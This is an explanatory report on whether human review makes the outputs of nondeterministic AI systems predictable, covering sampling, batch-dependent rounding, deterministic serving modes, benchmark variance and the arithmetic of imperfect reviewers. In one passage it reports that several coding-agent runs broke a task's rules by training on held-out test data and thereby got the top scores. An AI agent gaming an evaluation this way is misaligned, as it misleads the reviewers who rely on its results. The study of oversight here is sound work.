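# Does human review make the outputs of nondeterministic AI systems predictable?

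## What a review layer is and what "predictable" can mean

An AI system is nondeterministic if it can give different outputs for the same input. Chatbots, coding assistants and other systems built on large language models usually behave this way, largely because they choose each piece of text by a weighted random draw from several likely candidates. Organisations that want dependable results often add a review layer, a step in which a person approves, edits, rejects or escalates an output before anyone uses it. People commonly call this arrangement "human in the loop".

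A human reviewer might make results more predictable in two senses. Results may become more accurate, meaning they are right more often, or more consistent, meaning they vary less when the same case recurs. A reviewer could improve one without improving the other.

Some hospitals use a language model to draft replies to messages that patients send their doctors through an online portal, and a doctor approves each reply before it goes out. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* counted 35 studies of such drafts published between 2023 and 2025, including live pilots in Epic, a widely used patient-record system. Clinicians in the pilots used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they did use. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 health professionals at one large health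 system in New York City used 19.4% of their drafts. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a live trial in which physicians kept the pleasantries and changed the substance.

Suppose a patient writes that a new blood pressure tablet makes them dizzy when they stand up. One run of the model drafts a reply suggesting a clinic visit this week, another advises waiting a few days, and a third tells the patient to stop taking the tablet. Suppose also that the clinic's doctors agree the visit is the right advice. The way the clinic has set up the review determines what the reviewing doctor can do about the other two drafts.

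### The forms review takes

| Form | What the doctor works from | What the doctor can change |
|---|---|---|
| Approve or reject | One draft | Whether it goes out |
| Edit | One draft | Any word of it, including the advice |
| Choose among drafts | Several drafts for the same message | Which one goes out |
| Second reader | A draft that a colleague also checks | Whether the colleague's verdict stands |
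| Spot check | A sample of replies already sent | Future replies, through the prompt, the rules or the model |
| Escalation | A draft that a rule or a colleague has singled out | Who decides, and with how much time |

A doctor who can only approve or reject a draft cannot repair it. Rejecting it means running the model again, and the new draft may be better or worse. A doctor who can edit the draft has much more control over the advice, but the edits also reflect the doctor's own habits, so two doctors who start from the same draft may send different advice. A doctor who chooses among several drafts can see that the model's answers vary, but choosing doesn't help if every draft contains the same mistake.

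According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the EU's AI Act bars anyone from acting on a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as face recognition at a distance, until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The rule allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

Spot checks are a borderline case, because the reply has already reached the patient. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish real-time oversight, where someone corrects a single output before it does harm, from systemic oversight, where someone monitors results in bulk and retrains or redesigns the system. Most spot checks contribute to systemic oversight. For example, the tutors in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) read logs of students' conversations with an AI and gave feedback on its answers.

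Escalation needs a trigger. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) lists sensitive data, irreversible operations and confidence below a threshold as typical triggers for AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. A clinic might send every message that mentions chest pain straight to a nurse.

The options on a reviewer's screen are a poor guide to how they review in practice. The University of Kent's *Is a Human in the Loop Enough?* gives a hypothetical example in which university staff see an AI's summary of a student's enquiry and three buttons: approve, edit or refer. If approval takes one click and rejection requires a written justification, the workflow favours approval. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in language-model applications, distinguishes ceremonial review, a formal sign-off, from substantive review, in which the reviewer questions the evidence and reasoning.

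Kevin Baum and Johann Laux go further by separating a person whose contribution the process needs to produce anything from a person who stands outside the process and can correct it. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* adopts their taxonomy. On their account, only the person outside provides oversight. A doctor who routinely passes every draft is a required step in the process and provides none.

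### Four meanings of "predictable"

In the strictest sense, "predictable" means that the same input always produces the same output, word for word. A stored template meets this standard, but a model that writes each reply afresh usually doesn't. The doctor's review can't fix this, because approving a reply keeps whatever wording the model produced, and editing it adds the doctor's own.

The second meaning of "predictable" is that the system makes the same decision every time, so the dizzy patient is told to "come in this week" on every run, even if the wording changes. Most patients would not care about the wording, but they might care a great deal about the decision. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures something close to this second meaning for agents. Its "outcome consistency" measure records whether an agent consistently succeeds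 or consistently fails on repeated attempts at the same task. The paper separately scores whether the agent takes the same steps, because an agent that reaches the same result by different routes can be harder to audit.

The third meaning of "predictable" is that output stays within stated limits. A clinic could let the advice vary but require that no reply tell a patient to stop a prescribed drug, and that every reply include the emergency number and stay under 200 words. Software can check for the number and the length, and these checks are deterministic, so they give the same result on the same text every time. The drug rule is harder to automate because a draft can suggest stopping a drug indirectly in many ways. A reply that wrongly tells a patient to "wait a few days" could still meet all of these limits.

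The fourth meaning, a known and stable error rate, comes from safety engineering. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. A clinic with a known error rate would know, for example, that 2 in every 100 replies it sends contain an error, month after month, but not which 2. This helps whoever runs or insures the clinic but is of little use to the patient. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) point out in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that incident reports give no rate without a count of exposure, so a clinic that logs complaints but not replies doesn't know its error rate. They add that the evidence stops being valid when the model, the documents it draws on or its tools change.

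A system can easily meet one of these standards and fail another. A template that tells every dizzy patient to stop the tablet always gives the same wording and the same decision, but it breaks the clinic's limits and is wrong every time. Conversely, the clinic with the steady 2% error rate may never send the same letter twice.

### Measuring review

A reviewer's catch rate is the share of wrong outputs they flag, and their false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs they flag as wrong. Suppose 100 of 1,000 drafts are wrong, and the doctor flags 60 of them along with 45 of the 900 correct ones. The catch rate is 60% and the false-alarm rate is 5%. The other 40 wrong drafts go out as escaped errors, meaning errors still present after review. Errors that the doctor adds while editing should be counted separately.

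Neither rate means much alone, since a doctor who flags every draft catches every error. This is why Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which the overseer gathers cues until there is enough evidence to step in. The rates also ignore severity, which matters a lot because the 40 escaped errors could be clumsy phrases or wrong doses. *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a simulation in which primary care doctors missed about two thirds of the errors in AI drafts.

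The basic measure of consistency, as opposed to accuracy, is run-to-run agreement, the chance that two runs on the same input end in the same decision. If the runs are independent, agreement is the sum of the squared probabilities of the possible decisions. If the model gives the right advice, a visit, on 70% of runs, but recommends waiting on 20% and stopping the tablet on 10%, its accuracy is 70% and its agreement is only 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54, or 54%.

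Rabanser and colleagues score an agent's consistency on a task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is its probability of success. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. It equals twice the plain agreement rate, *p*² + (1 − *p*)², minus 1. This rescaling corrects for the 50% agreement that coin flips would produce.

Under this formula, two systems can be equally accurate but differ in consistency. Suppose one system always fails on the same 10 messages out of 100, and another has a 10% chance of failing on any message. Both are 90% accurate, but the first scores 1 for consistency and the second scores 0.64. A clinic could learn which messages the first system gets wrong and keep them for a doctor, but it couldn't do this with the second, because any message might go wrong. Accuracy and consistency don't reliably rise together in real models either.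 Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models and found that smaller ones were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so.

Kappa applies the same kind of correction to agreement between two judges. The formula is (*observed agreement* − *chance agreement*) / (1 − *chance agreement*), so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Suppose two doctors read the same 100 drafts, each approves 90, and their verdicts match on 88. Two doctors who each approved 90% at random would match on 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so kappa is only 0.06 / 0.18, or about 0.33. Raw agreement overstates reviewers' consistency when they approve nearly everything, as they usually do in a review queue.

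To learn whether review makes outcomes more alike, someone has to send the same message through both the model and the doctor more than once, ideally with different doctors, and compare the final letters.

### Three positions on human review

European lawmakers treat human review as a safeguard against harm. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems in use. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard, override or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion against other available evidence. The aim, in the European Commission's text, is to "prevent or minimise the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights", in particular risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements. Article 14 does not require that the same case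 get the same result twice, so one can defend it without believing that review makes outcomes uniform. Rabanser and colleagues offer some support from practice for treating review as a safeguard. They call the human who approves an output before it takes effect a "reliability backstop", and credit this arrangement with the wide adoption of coding assistants that are still imperfectly reliable.

Article 14 does not yet apply. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026 according to the law firm Cooley, postponed it. The National Law Review reports that the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education and credit, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI inside products that EU safety law already covers, Article 14 applies from 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.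 These products include medical devices, so the later date would also apply to a tool that drafts replies to patients if regulators classed it as a medical device.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), by Ben Green of the University of Michigan, surveys 41 policies and argues that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require. Green argues that the policies then create a "false sense of security" in which agencies adopt faulty tools because a human is nominally in charge, and that human takes the blame. Green also warns that human discretion can make decisions less consistent. Workload is part of the problem, and Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes Green's later remark that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review. Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using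 it at all and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works.

Later critics disagree about how serious the problem is. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that overseeing AI wears down the skills and attention that oversight needs. They also describe "approval fatigue", in which users keep clicking yes without looking. They still think better design can help, and recommend deliberate friction, rotation of reviewers and practice to maintain skills. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, is more pessimistic. It argues that general-purpose AI automates the analysis itself, so an organisation saves time only to the extent that its staff stop checking. This seems right for work where checking takes as long as doing, such as summarising a long case file. It is less convincing for the dizzy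 patient, because a doctor reading the draft can immediately see the instruction to stop the tablet.

Engineers have a different answer. The software engineer Vivek Haldar, who puts it most confidently, argues in *But LLMs are not deterministic!* that engineering has always built reliable systems from unreliable parts. Computers manage memory and schedule competing tasks in unpredictable ways, and layers of error handling hide this from the user. In his view, language models can be handled the same way, with clear specifications, automatic tests and human validation as the layers. But Haldar's best case is programming, where a developer can run the code and see whether it works. A letter to a patient has no equivalent test, so far more depends on the doctor's review.

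Pan and colleagues have the same aim and are more careful about the arithmetic. If a model errs on 10% of cases and a checker misses 10% of errors, the combined failure rate is 1% only if the checker still misses just 10% of the errors this model actually makes. They warn against multiplying component reliabilities without evidence that the components fail independently, and cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. A doctor is at least a different kind of component from a language model, but the doctor reads the draft before settling on an answer. Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision when they see it before forming their own.

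## Why the same input produces different outputs

A language model writes a reply one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. To produce each token, the model reads the clinic's instructions, the patient's message and whatever it has already written of the reply. It then computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax converts the scores into probabilities, and the software draws one token at random according to those probabilities. The software adds that token to the reply and repeats the process until it draws a token that marks the end.

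Softmax gives token *i* the probability

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

where *z*ᵢ is the token's score and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. *T* is the temperature, which the operator can usually set. A low temperature magnifies the gaps between scores, so the leading token wins more often, and a high temperature shrinks them. Suppose the draft to the dizzy patient has reached "You should", and only three words have a realistic chance of coming next:

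| Next word | Score | Chance at *T* = 2 | Chance at *T* = 1 | Chance at *T* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| come | 2 | 51% | 67% | 87% |
| wait | 1 | 31% | 24% | 12% |
| stop | 0 | 19% | 9% | 2% |

At a temperature of zero, the formula would divide by zero, so by convention the software skips the random draw and picks the highest-scoring token.

A single sampled token can determine the rest of the letter. If the model samples "wait", its next input contains "You should wait", and the most likely continuations are a number of days and some reassurance. Ordinary generation doesn't go back and replace tokens.

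Small chances of disagreement also add up. Suppose a reply has 20 points where more than one continuation is plausible, and two runs that have matched so far have a 98% chance of matching at the next point. The probability that the two replies are identical is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. With 100 such points, it falls to about 13%. Differently worded replies can still give the same advice, so in the 20-point example the advice is the same at least 67% of the time, and perhaps much more often.

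### Why variation survives at temperature zero

The same input often produces different texts even when the temperature is set to zero, which removes the random draw. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab (September 2025), explains why. It reports a test in which Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different texts.

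All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 runs gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". Two runs picked at random therefore had a 98.4% chance of agreeing at that point, close to the figure in the worked example. After 1,000 tokens, the most common text appeared in only 78 runs, so two random runs had at most an 8% chance of matching word for word.

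The same input produces different outputs because of rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits can get two different totals when it adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and does the same after adding the second 4, so the total is 1,000. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and then rounds 1,008 up to 1,010.

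A language model adds up long lists of numbers for every token, and the order of addition depends on how busy the server is. Servers process many users' requests together in a batch to make better use of the chip. The chip may split a list in half and add both halves at once when it has only one request, but add each list from start to finish when many requests already keep it busy. Because the chip rounds as it adds, a different order can slightly change the total. The model's scores for the same input can therefore shift very slightly depending on how many other people's requests arrive at the same moment.

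When He repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same data, the results were identical to the last bit. This is evidence against the popular explanation that outputs vary because a chip's parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order. A server that received exactly the same set of requests would give the same answers. But the clinic cannot control which other requests the server receives, so the variation looks random from its side.

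Such tiny shifts matter only when the two most likely tokens are nearly tied. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark for grammar and translation, treats this as the main difference between temperature zero and sampling. At temperature zero, outputs vary only at the few near-ties, while sampling can change the answer anywhere the model is less than certain. Reasoning models vary most because they write long working notes before answering, so an early difference has more text in which to grow.

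Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 350 requests through Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, first one at a time and then again on a busy server. Every reply was 512 tokens long. The two replies to a request usually matched for hundreds of tokens, but once a single token differed, most pairs differed again almost immediately.

### Deterministic modes and what they cost

Horace He fixed this by rewriting the arithmetic so that the chip adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With the new code, all 1,000 Feynman texts were identical. He measured the slowdown on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, where a 26-second job took 55 seconds with the new code, or 42 after some tuning.

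Two open-source programs for serving models, vLLM and SGLang, now offer this as an option that the operator must turn on. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* explains that the mode can also fix the random draws. Software generates these draws from a seed, a number that determines the whole sequence, and SGLang uses 42 unless the operator chooses another. A model can therefore produce exactly the same output from the same input even at a temperature above zero.

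In LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), the SGLang team reported that jobs took 34% longer on average in deterministic mode with two of the three set-ups it tried. The team recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still labels vLLM's batch-invariant mode a beta and warns that it may affect performance, without giving a figure. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *CoRun* that, on large models, this mode cut throughput, the number of tokens the server produces per second, by up to 74%.

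Asking for deterministic output on one request can slow the others in its batch. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests together in SGLang and asked for deterministic output on only one. The whole batch switched to the slower arithmetic used for deterministic output, and throughput fell from 931 tokens a second to 415.

Researchers have built faster ways to make outputs repeatable. Gond and colleagues let the server generate text at full speed, then recheck it in blocks of fixed size and discard everything after a mismatch. Requests that don't need exact repetition skip the check. Zhao and colleagues pad every batch with dummy entries so that its size never changes while the server is generating replies. Their method produced 15% to 324% more tokens per second than vLLM's deterministic mode, but it needs a busy server, because on a quiet one padding takes up most of the chip's computation.

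Zhao and colleagues also tested the recheck-and-discard method and found that some models' outputs are much harder to reproduce than others'. The method discarded 24% of the tokens from Qwen3-32B and 45% of those from a similarly sized "mixture of experts" model, which sends each token through only a few of its many internal subnetworks. The team suggests that a rounding difference can send a token to different subnetworks, which then perform different calculations.

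Commercial-grade deterministic modes also fail in some cases. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested whether recent versions of vLLM and SGLang computed the same scores, to the last bit, under different conditions. They varied the batch, how the server split a long prompt, and whether it reused stored work from an earlier request. On Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's deterministic mode passed every comparison, while SGLang's passed with only one of two software components. On Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model from 2025, both programs failed some comparisons in every category. Scores can differ without changing any word of the output, so this test is stricter than most users need. Qin and colleagues' own server passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, but it runs slower than vLLM and SGLang in their normal modes.

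Only whoever runs the server can switch these modes on, so a clinic that rents a closed model through a company's interface can use only the settings the company offers. Anthropic warns in its documentation, quoted in *GYROval* (2026), that at temperature zero "results will not be fully deterministic".

### How much repeated runs differ

Outputs that differ in wording often give the same answer. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) compared ways to lay out software tests by having Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model that newer ones have since replaced, write code. At temperature zero, the model produced 6 to 11 different versions per experiment. All of them were correct, and they differed in variable names, comments and layout.

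In older models, temperature strongly affects how much the wording varies between runs. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) measured the share of distinct texts among repeated runs of two models from 2024. At temperature zero, the share was about 24% for GPT-4o-mini and 9% for Llama 3.1 8B. At 0.7, almost every run produced a new text.

Some models ignore the temperature setting. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) describes an economist's experiment that included DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model for which changing the temperature has no effect, according to its documentation. Two runs of the same prompt, both with the temperature nominally set to zero, reached the same correct answer by different steps.

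Differences in the answers themselves matter more, and the best evidence on current models comes from Google. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, asking each question six times at the providers' default settings. Many of the questions involve reading a picture, such as counting the mugs without steam. The table shows five of the models. Its last column gives the chance that a model gets all 16 answers right when it tries each of four closely related questions four times.

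| Model | Right on one try | Right at least once in four tries | Right on all four tries | Right on all 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6% | 89.4% | 76.3% | 41.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

The error rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of seven earlier models had failed. The gaps between columns are more informative. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the gap between "at least once in four" and "all four" is only 0.4 points, so it misses nearly the same questions every time. For GPT-6 Luna, a smaller and cheaper model, the gap is 24.5 points, so it misses many questions on some attempts but not others.

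Models also vary on questions that have no right answer. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) gave eight models an opinion survey more than once. On average, a model picked different options on 13% of the survey's topics the second time, ranging from 5% for Claude Opus 5 to 21% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Two different models disagreed 22% of the time on average, so asking DeepSeek V4 Flash twice produced about as much disagreement as asking two different models once.

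A system's total score can stay nearly the same across runs even when many of its individual answers change. *MemCode* (2026), which concerns long-term memory for AI agents, ran GPT-4o-mini six times at temperature zero on 1,540 questions, and the best and worst runs were only 13 correct answers apart. More than 13 answers may have changed, because two runs with the same total can miss different questions. *AgentLens* (2026) ran a coding agent built on GLM-5.1, a Chinese open-weight model, five times on 32 test cases. The overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale, but 16 cases passed on some runs and failed on others. Of the rest, 15 passed every time and one failed every time.

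### Agents and changing models

An agent has more chances to vary between runs than a model that writes a single reply. It calls tools, for instance to search records, run code or edit files, and each result becomes part of the input for its next step. A search can return different pages on different days, and a slow program can time out on one run and finish on the next. An early difference in the agent's own text can also lead it to call a different tool, which changes the information it has for the rest of the task.

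In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran 12 coding set-ups ten times each on 500 real software problems, using models from 2025. For each set-up, the share of problems solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst runs. Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the spread. Two attempts at the same problem often diverged within the first few percent of their text.

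The gap on individual problems was far larger. One agent solved 34.4% of problems on a single attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% on all five. Results on office work vary similarly. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, an agent built on Qwen scored 0.80 on one run of an expense claim and 0.10 on another. An agent built on a different model, Doubao, performed consistently but poorly, scoring 0.10 on all three of its runs. Running time and cost also vary between runs, and Rabanser and colleagues score agents separately on this variation.

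In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, running each of six combinations of agent and model 52 times. Results from identical runs of one combination typically varied more than the combinations' averages differed from each other. When they compared two combinations using three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

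Ten of their 312 runs broke the task's rules on data, for example by training on records set aside for testing. Those ten included the seven highest scores, so a reviewer who compared the runs and chose the top result without reading the code would have chosen one that broke the rules.

The model itself can also change. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka fixed each agent's version and each model's name, but they point out that a hosting company can change the software, load and routing behind that name at any time. Kelly and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash while writing their questions, but by the time they ran the full test, requests for it went to Gemini 3.6 Flash, so they left 3.5 Flash out of the results.

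A clinic could watch for such changes by sending the same test messages every month, but ordinary variation makes small changes hard to detect. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka cite a calculation by Bjarnason and colleagues that detecting a 2-point improvement on the 500 software problems takes about nine runs, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes about 36.

### What exact repetition leaves unsolved

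A server that always returns the same output for the same input can still be wrong every time, like the template that tells every dizzy patient to stop taking the tablet. In Kelly and colleagues' test, about half of the shortfall in the strictest score came from questions that a model got wrong on all six runs, and exact repetition can't correct those answers.

The way the clinic makes its model deterministic also affects the replies patients get. The model in the earlier example is right on 70% of runs but says to stop the tablet on 10%. Fixing the random seed makes it repeat one of its possible replies on every run, so there is a 10% chance that the patient's message always gets the reply "stop the tablet". Over many such messages, accuracy stays near 70%, while the rate at which two runs on the same message agree rises from 54% to 100%.

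Temperature zero favours the output the model finds most likely. If the advice were a single token, a model that is right about a message 70% of the time would always be right about it at temperature zero, and one that is right 40% of the time might always be wrong. *GYROval* reports a similar warning from the researcher Miller that lowering the temperature may just turn variation between runs into variation between questions.

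Lowering the temperature can raise or lower accuracy, sometimes by a lot. Bjarnason and colleagues ran DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for coding agents, with their own simple agent software and found that it solved 31.4% of problems at a temperature of 1 but 20.4% at zero. Another model, Devstral 2, did about equally well at 0.2 and at zero. An operator who lowers the temperature to get steadier answers should therefore check that the answers haven't become worse.

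The bigger limitation is that the clinic almost never receives the same message twice. One patient writes "dizzy when I stand up since the new tablets" and another writes "new BP pills, head spins getting out of bed". Most people would call these the same case, but they are different inputs, so a deterministic server could consistently tell the first patient to come in and the second to wait.

Kelly and colleagues tested this most directly, using sets of four questions that call for the same skill but differ in surface details such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture. Claude Fable 5.2 was right on 93.4% of single tries but had only a 73.7% chance of getting all 16 answers right. Failing one question in a set only weakly predicted failing the others. When one of the 12 best models failed anywhere in a set, it usually had trouble with only one question and answered the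 other three correctly on all six runs. In one spatial reasoning set, 15 of the 18 models had trouble with the same version. Some of the changes also alter the correct answer, so the test is harder than one that only rewords questions.

The evidence on rewording alone is more mixed. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models*, slight changes to the prompt raised GPT-4o-mini's share of distinct texts at temperature zero from 24% to 57%, though this measures differences in wording, not in answers. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* reworded the 18 items of a second questionnaire and gave it to eight models ten times each. The average scores hardly changed. Averages over many items and runs can stay stable while single answers change, so this result is more reassuring for someone tracking the clinic's replies as a whole than for a patient who described their dizziness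 in unusual words.

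## What mathematics predicts when an imperfect reviewer checks a variable system

Exact repetition can't turn a wrong reply into a right one, so a clinic that wants better answers still needs someone to check them. Some short algebra shows what to expect from the check. It uses four numbers:

- *p*, the chance that the system's output is right
- *d*, the reviewer's catch rate
- *a*, the reviewer's false-alarm rate
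- *r*, the chance that an output ends up right once the reviewer has flagged it, whether the reviewer rewrites it or runs the model again

A reply can end up right by three routes. A right draft may pass without a flag, which has probability *p*(1 − *a*). A right draft may draw a false alarm and still come out right, with probability *par*. Or the reviewer may catch a wrong draft and repair it, with probability (1 − *p*)*dr*. Added together, these give the accuracy after review:

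*p*′ = *p*(1 − *a*(1 − *r*)) + (1 − *p*)*dr*

Factory inspectors, like people who review AI outputs, pass some bad items and reject some good ones. In 1975 the industrial engineers Case, Bennett and Schmidt published formulas for the average quality of goods after nine kinds of inspection when inspectors make these errors.

### When review raises accuracy

Review raises accuracy only if the reviewer repairs more wrong outputs than they spoil right ones:

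(1 − *p*)*dr* > *pa*(1 − *r*)

Two hypothetical clinics have doctors who are equally good at spotting errors. The first clinic's model is right 90% of the time, and 90% of flagged replies end up right after its doctors review them. The second clinic's model is right 98% of the time, but its doctors rework flagged replies in a hurry, and only half of those end up right.

| | 90% clinic | 98% clinic |
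|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 50% | 50% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 5% |
| Flagged replies that end up right | 90% | 50% |
| Wrong drafts repaired, per 1,000 drafts | 45 | 5 |
| Right drafts spoiled, per 1,000 drafts | 4.5 | 24.5 |
| Accuracy before review | 90% | 98% |
| Accuracy after review | 94.05% | 96.05% |

Review nearly halves the error rate at the 90% clinic and nearly doubles it at the 98% clinic. The quality of the model is part of the reason. Doctors at the 98% clinic can correct only 20 wrong drafts per thousand, but they can introduce errors into the other 980. Review by these hurried doctors would reduce errors only if the model were right less than about 91% of the time. For the doctors at the 90% clinic, that threshold is about 99%. If a clinic upgrades its model but keeps the same review process, review could therefore start adding more errors than it removes without the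 clinic noticing.

Using a single *r* for all flagged replies probably makes review look worse than it is. A doctor who takes a second look at a correct draft will often leave it alone. If the doctors at the 98% clinic kept 95% of the correct drafts they flagged, while still repairing only half of the wrong ones, they would spoil about 2.5 drafts per thousand and repair 5, so review would help slightly. The result depends heavily on what happens after a false alarm, and some models leave false alarms out. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, assume that a worker redoes the task only after detecting a real error. This is equivalent to setting *a* to zero in the formula above, which means checking can never lower accuracy.

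A reviewer can't simply choose a high catch rate and a low false-alarm rate. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) uses signal detection theory to split a checker's performance into sensitivity, which is how well they can tell right from wrong, and a criterion, which is how readily they object. Sensitivity is Φ⁻¹(*d*) − Φ⁻¹(*a*), where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the bell curve. The doctors at both clinics have a sensitivity of about 1.64. If they object more readily but their sensitivity stays the same, raising their catch rate to 80% also raises their false-alarm rate to about 21%. Accuracy then rises to 95.3% at the 90% clinic, because its doctors handle false alarms well, but falls to 88.5% at the 98% clinic.

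Giving reviewers more evidence works better than making them more suspicious. In the model in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026), evidence from a person's inspection adds to evidence from an automatic checker, which raises the catch rate at a fixed false-alarm rate. By that model's formula, doctors with a 50% catch rate would reach about 75% with twice as much independent evidence and 95% with four times as much, still with 5% false alarms. Opening the patient's record might supply such evidence, but reading the same draft twice probably wouldn't.

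### When review raises agreement

With only two possible answers and independent runs, agreement after review is *p*′² + (1 − *p*′)². It rises from 82% to about 88.8% at the 90% clinic and falls from about 96.1% to 92.4% at the 98% clinic.

Accuracy and agreement move together in these examples only because both clinics start well above 50%. Suppose a model is right on just 30% of runs for some awkward type of message. Review by the doctors from the 90% clinic would raise accuracy to about 61%, but agreement would fall from 58% to about 53%. Agreement would fall because the patient usually got the same wrong answer before review, while the answer after review depends much more on whether the doctor noticed the error.

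The formula also assumes that every message is equally hard. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) instead gives each problem in a coding test its own chance of success. If we do the same for each message in the clinic, average agreement equals the formula's result plus twice the variance of those chances across messages. The formula therefore understates agreement whenever some messages are harder for a model than others.

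Review can reduce agreement between runs even while it raises accuracy. Suppose the model is deterministic and, as in an earlier example, always fails on the same 10% of messages. Doctors with the same rates as those in the 90% clinic would again raise its accuracy to 94.05%, but agreement would fall from 100% to about 94.2%. The doctors repair the model's errors 45% of the time and leave them in place the other 55%, so two runs agree on only about half of those messages.

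| Model before review, 90% accurate | Accuracy after review | Agreement before | Agreement after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of error on every message | 94.05% | 82% | 88.8% |
| Always wrong on the same 10% of messages | 94.05% | 100% | 94.2% |

The doctors do the same work in both rows. The calculation assumes their judgement varies independently from one occasion to the next. If they made the same judgements and repairs every time, the deterministic model would keep its perfect agreement.

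### Splitting the variation that remains

The law of total variance shows how much of the final variation comes from the system and how much from the reviewer. Score a final reply *F* as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let *D* be the draft. Then

Var(*F*) = Var(E[*F* | *D*]) + E[Var(*F* | *D*)]

The first term on the right is variation that passes through from the system, because a correct draft is more likely to end up correct than a wrong one. The second is variation the reviewer adds, because the same draft can end up correct one time and wrong another. When all messages are equally hard, agreement equals 1 minus twice the total variance.

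| | 90% clinic | 98% clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Variance before review | 0.090 | 0.020 |
| Passes through from the system | 0.027 | 0.010 |
| Added by the reviewer | 0.029 | 0.028 |
| Variance after review | 0.056 | 0.038 |

Review removes much of the model's variation at both clinics. At the 90% clinic, the final reply is correct 99.5% of the time when the draft is correct and 45% of the time when it is wrong. The share of the model's variance that remains after review is the square of the difference between these rates, about 30%. If a doctor ignored the draft and wrote every reply from scratch, the two rates would be equal, and all the remaining variation would come from the doctor. At the 98% clinic, the doctors add more variance than the model's drafts had.

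The reviewer's share is harder to estimate than the model's. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) uses the same law to separate variation between questions from variation between a model's answers to one question. Wang observes that researchers can measure the second kind directly in a language model, but not in people, who can't completely forget what they thought the first time. A clinic would have to send the same draft to different doctors, or wait until a doctor no longer remembers it. The rates in this example are invented, and real reviewers may be more consistent or less.

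### What accepting or rejecting does to spread

Some outputs are amounts for which no single answer is right. Suppose an insurer's model uses photographs of a dented car to estimate the repair cost. Repeated runs on the same photographs give estimates that follow a bell curve with an average of $1,000 and a standard deviation of $100. A claims adjuster reviews each estimate and reruns the model until one falls within two standard deviations of the average, between $800 and $1,200.

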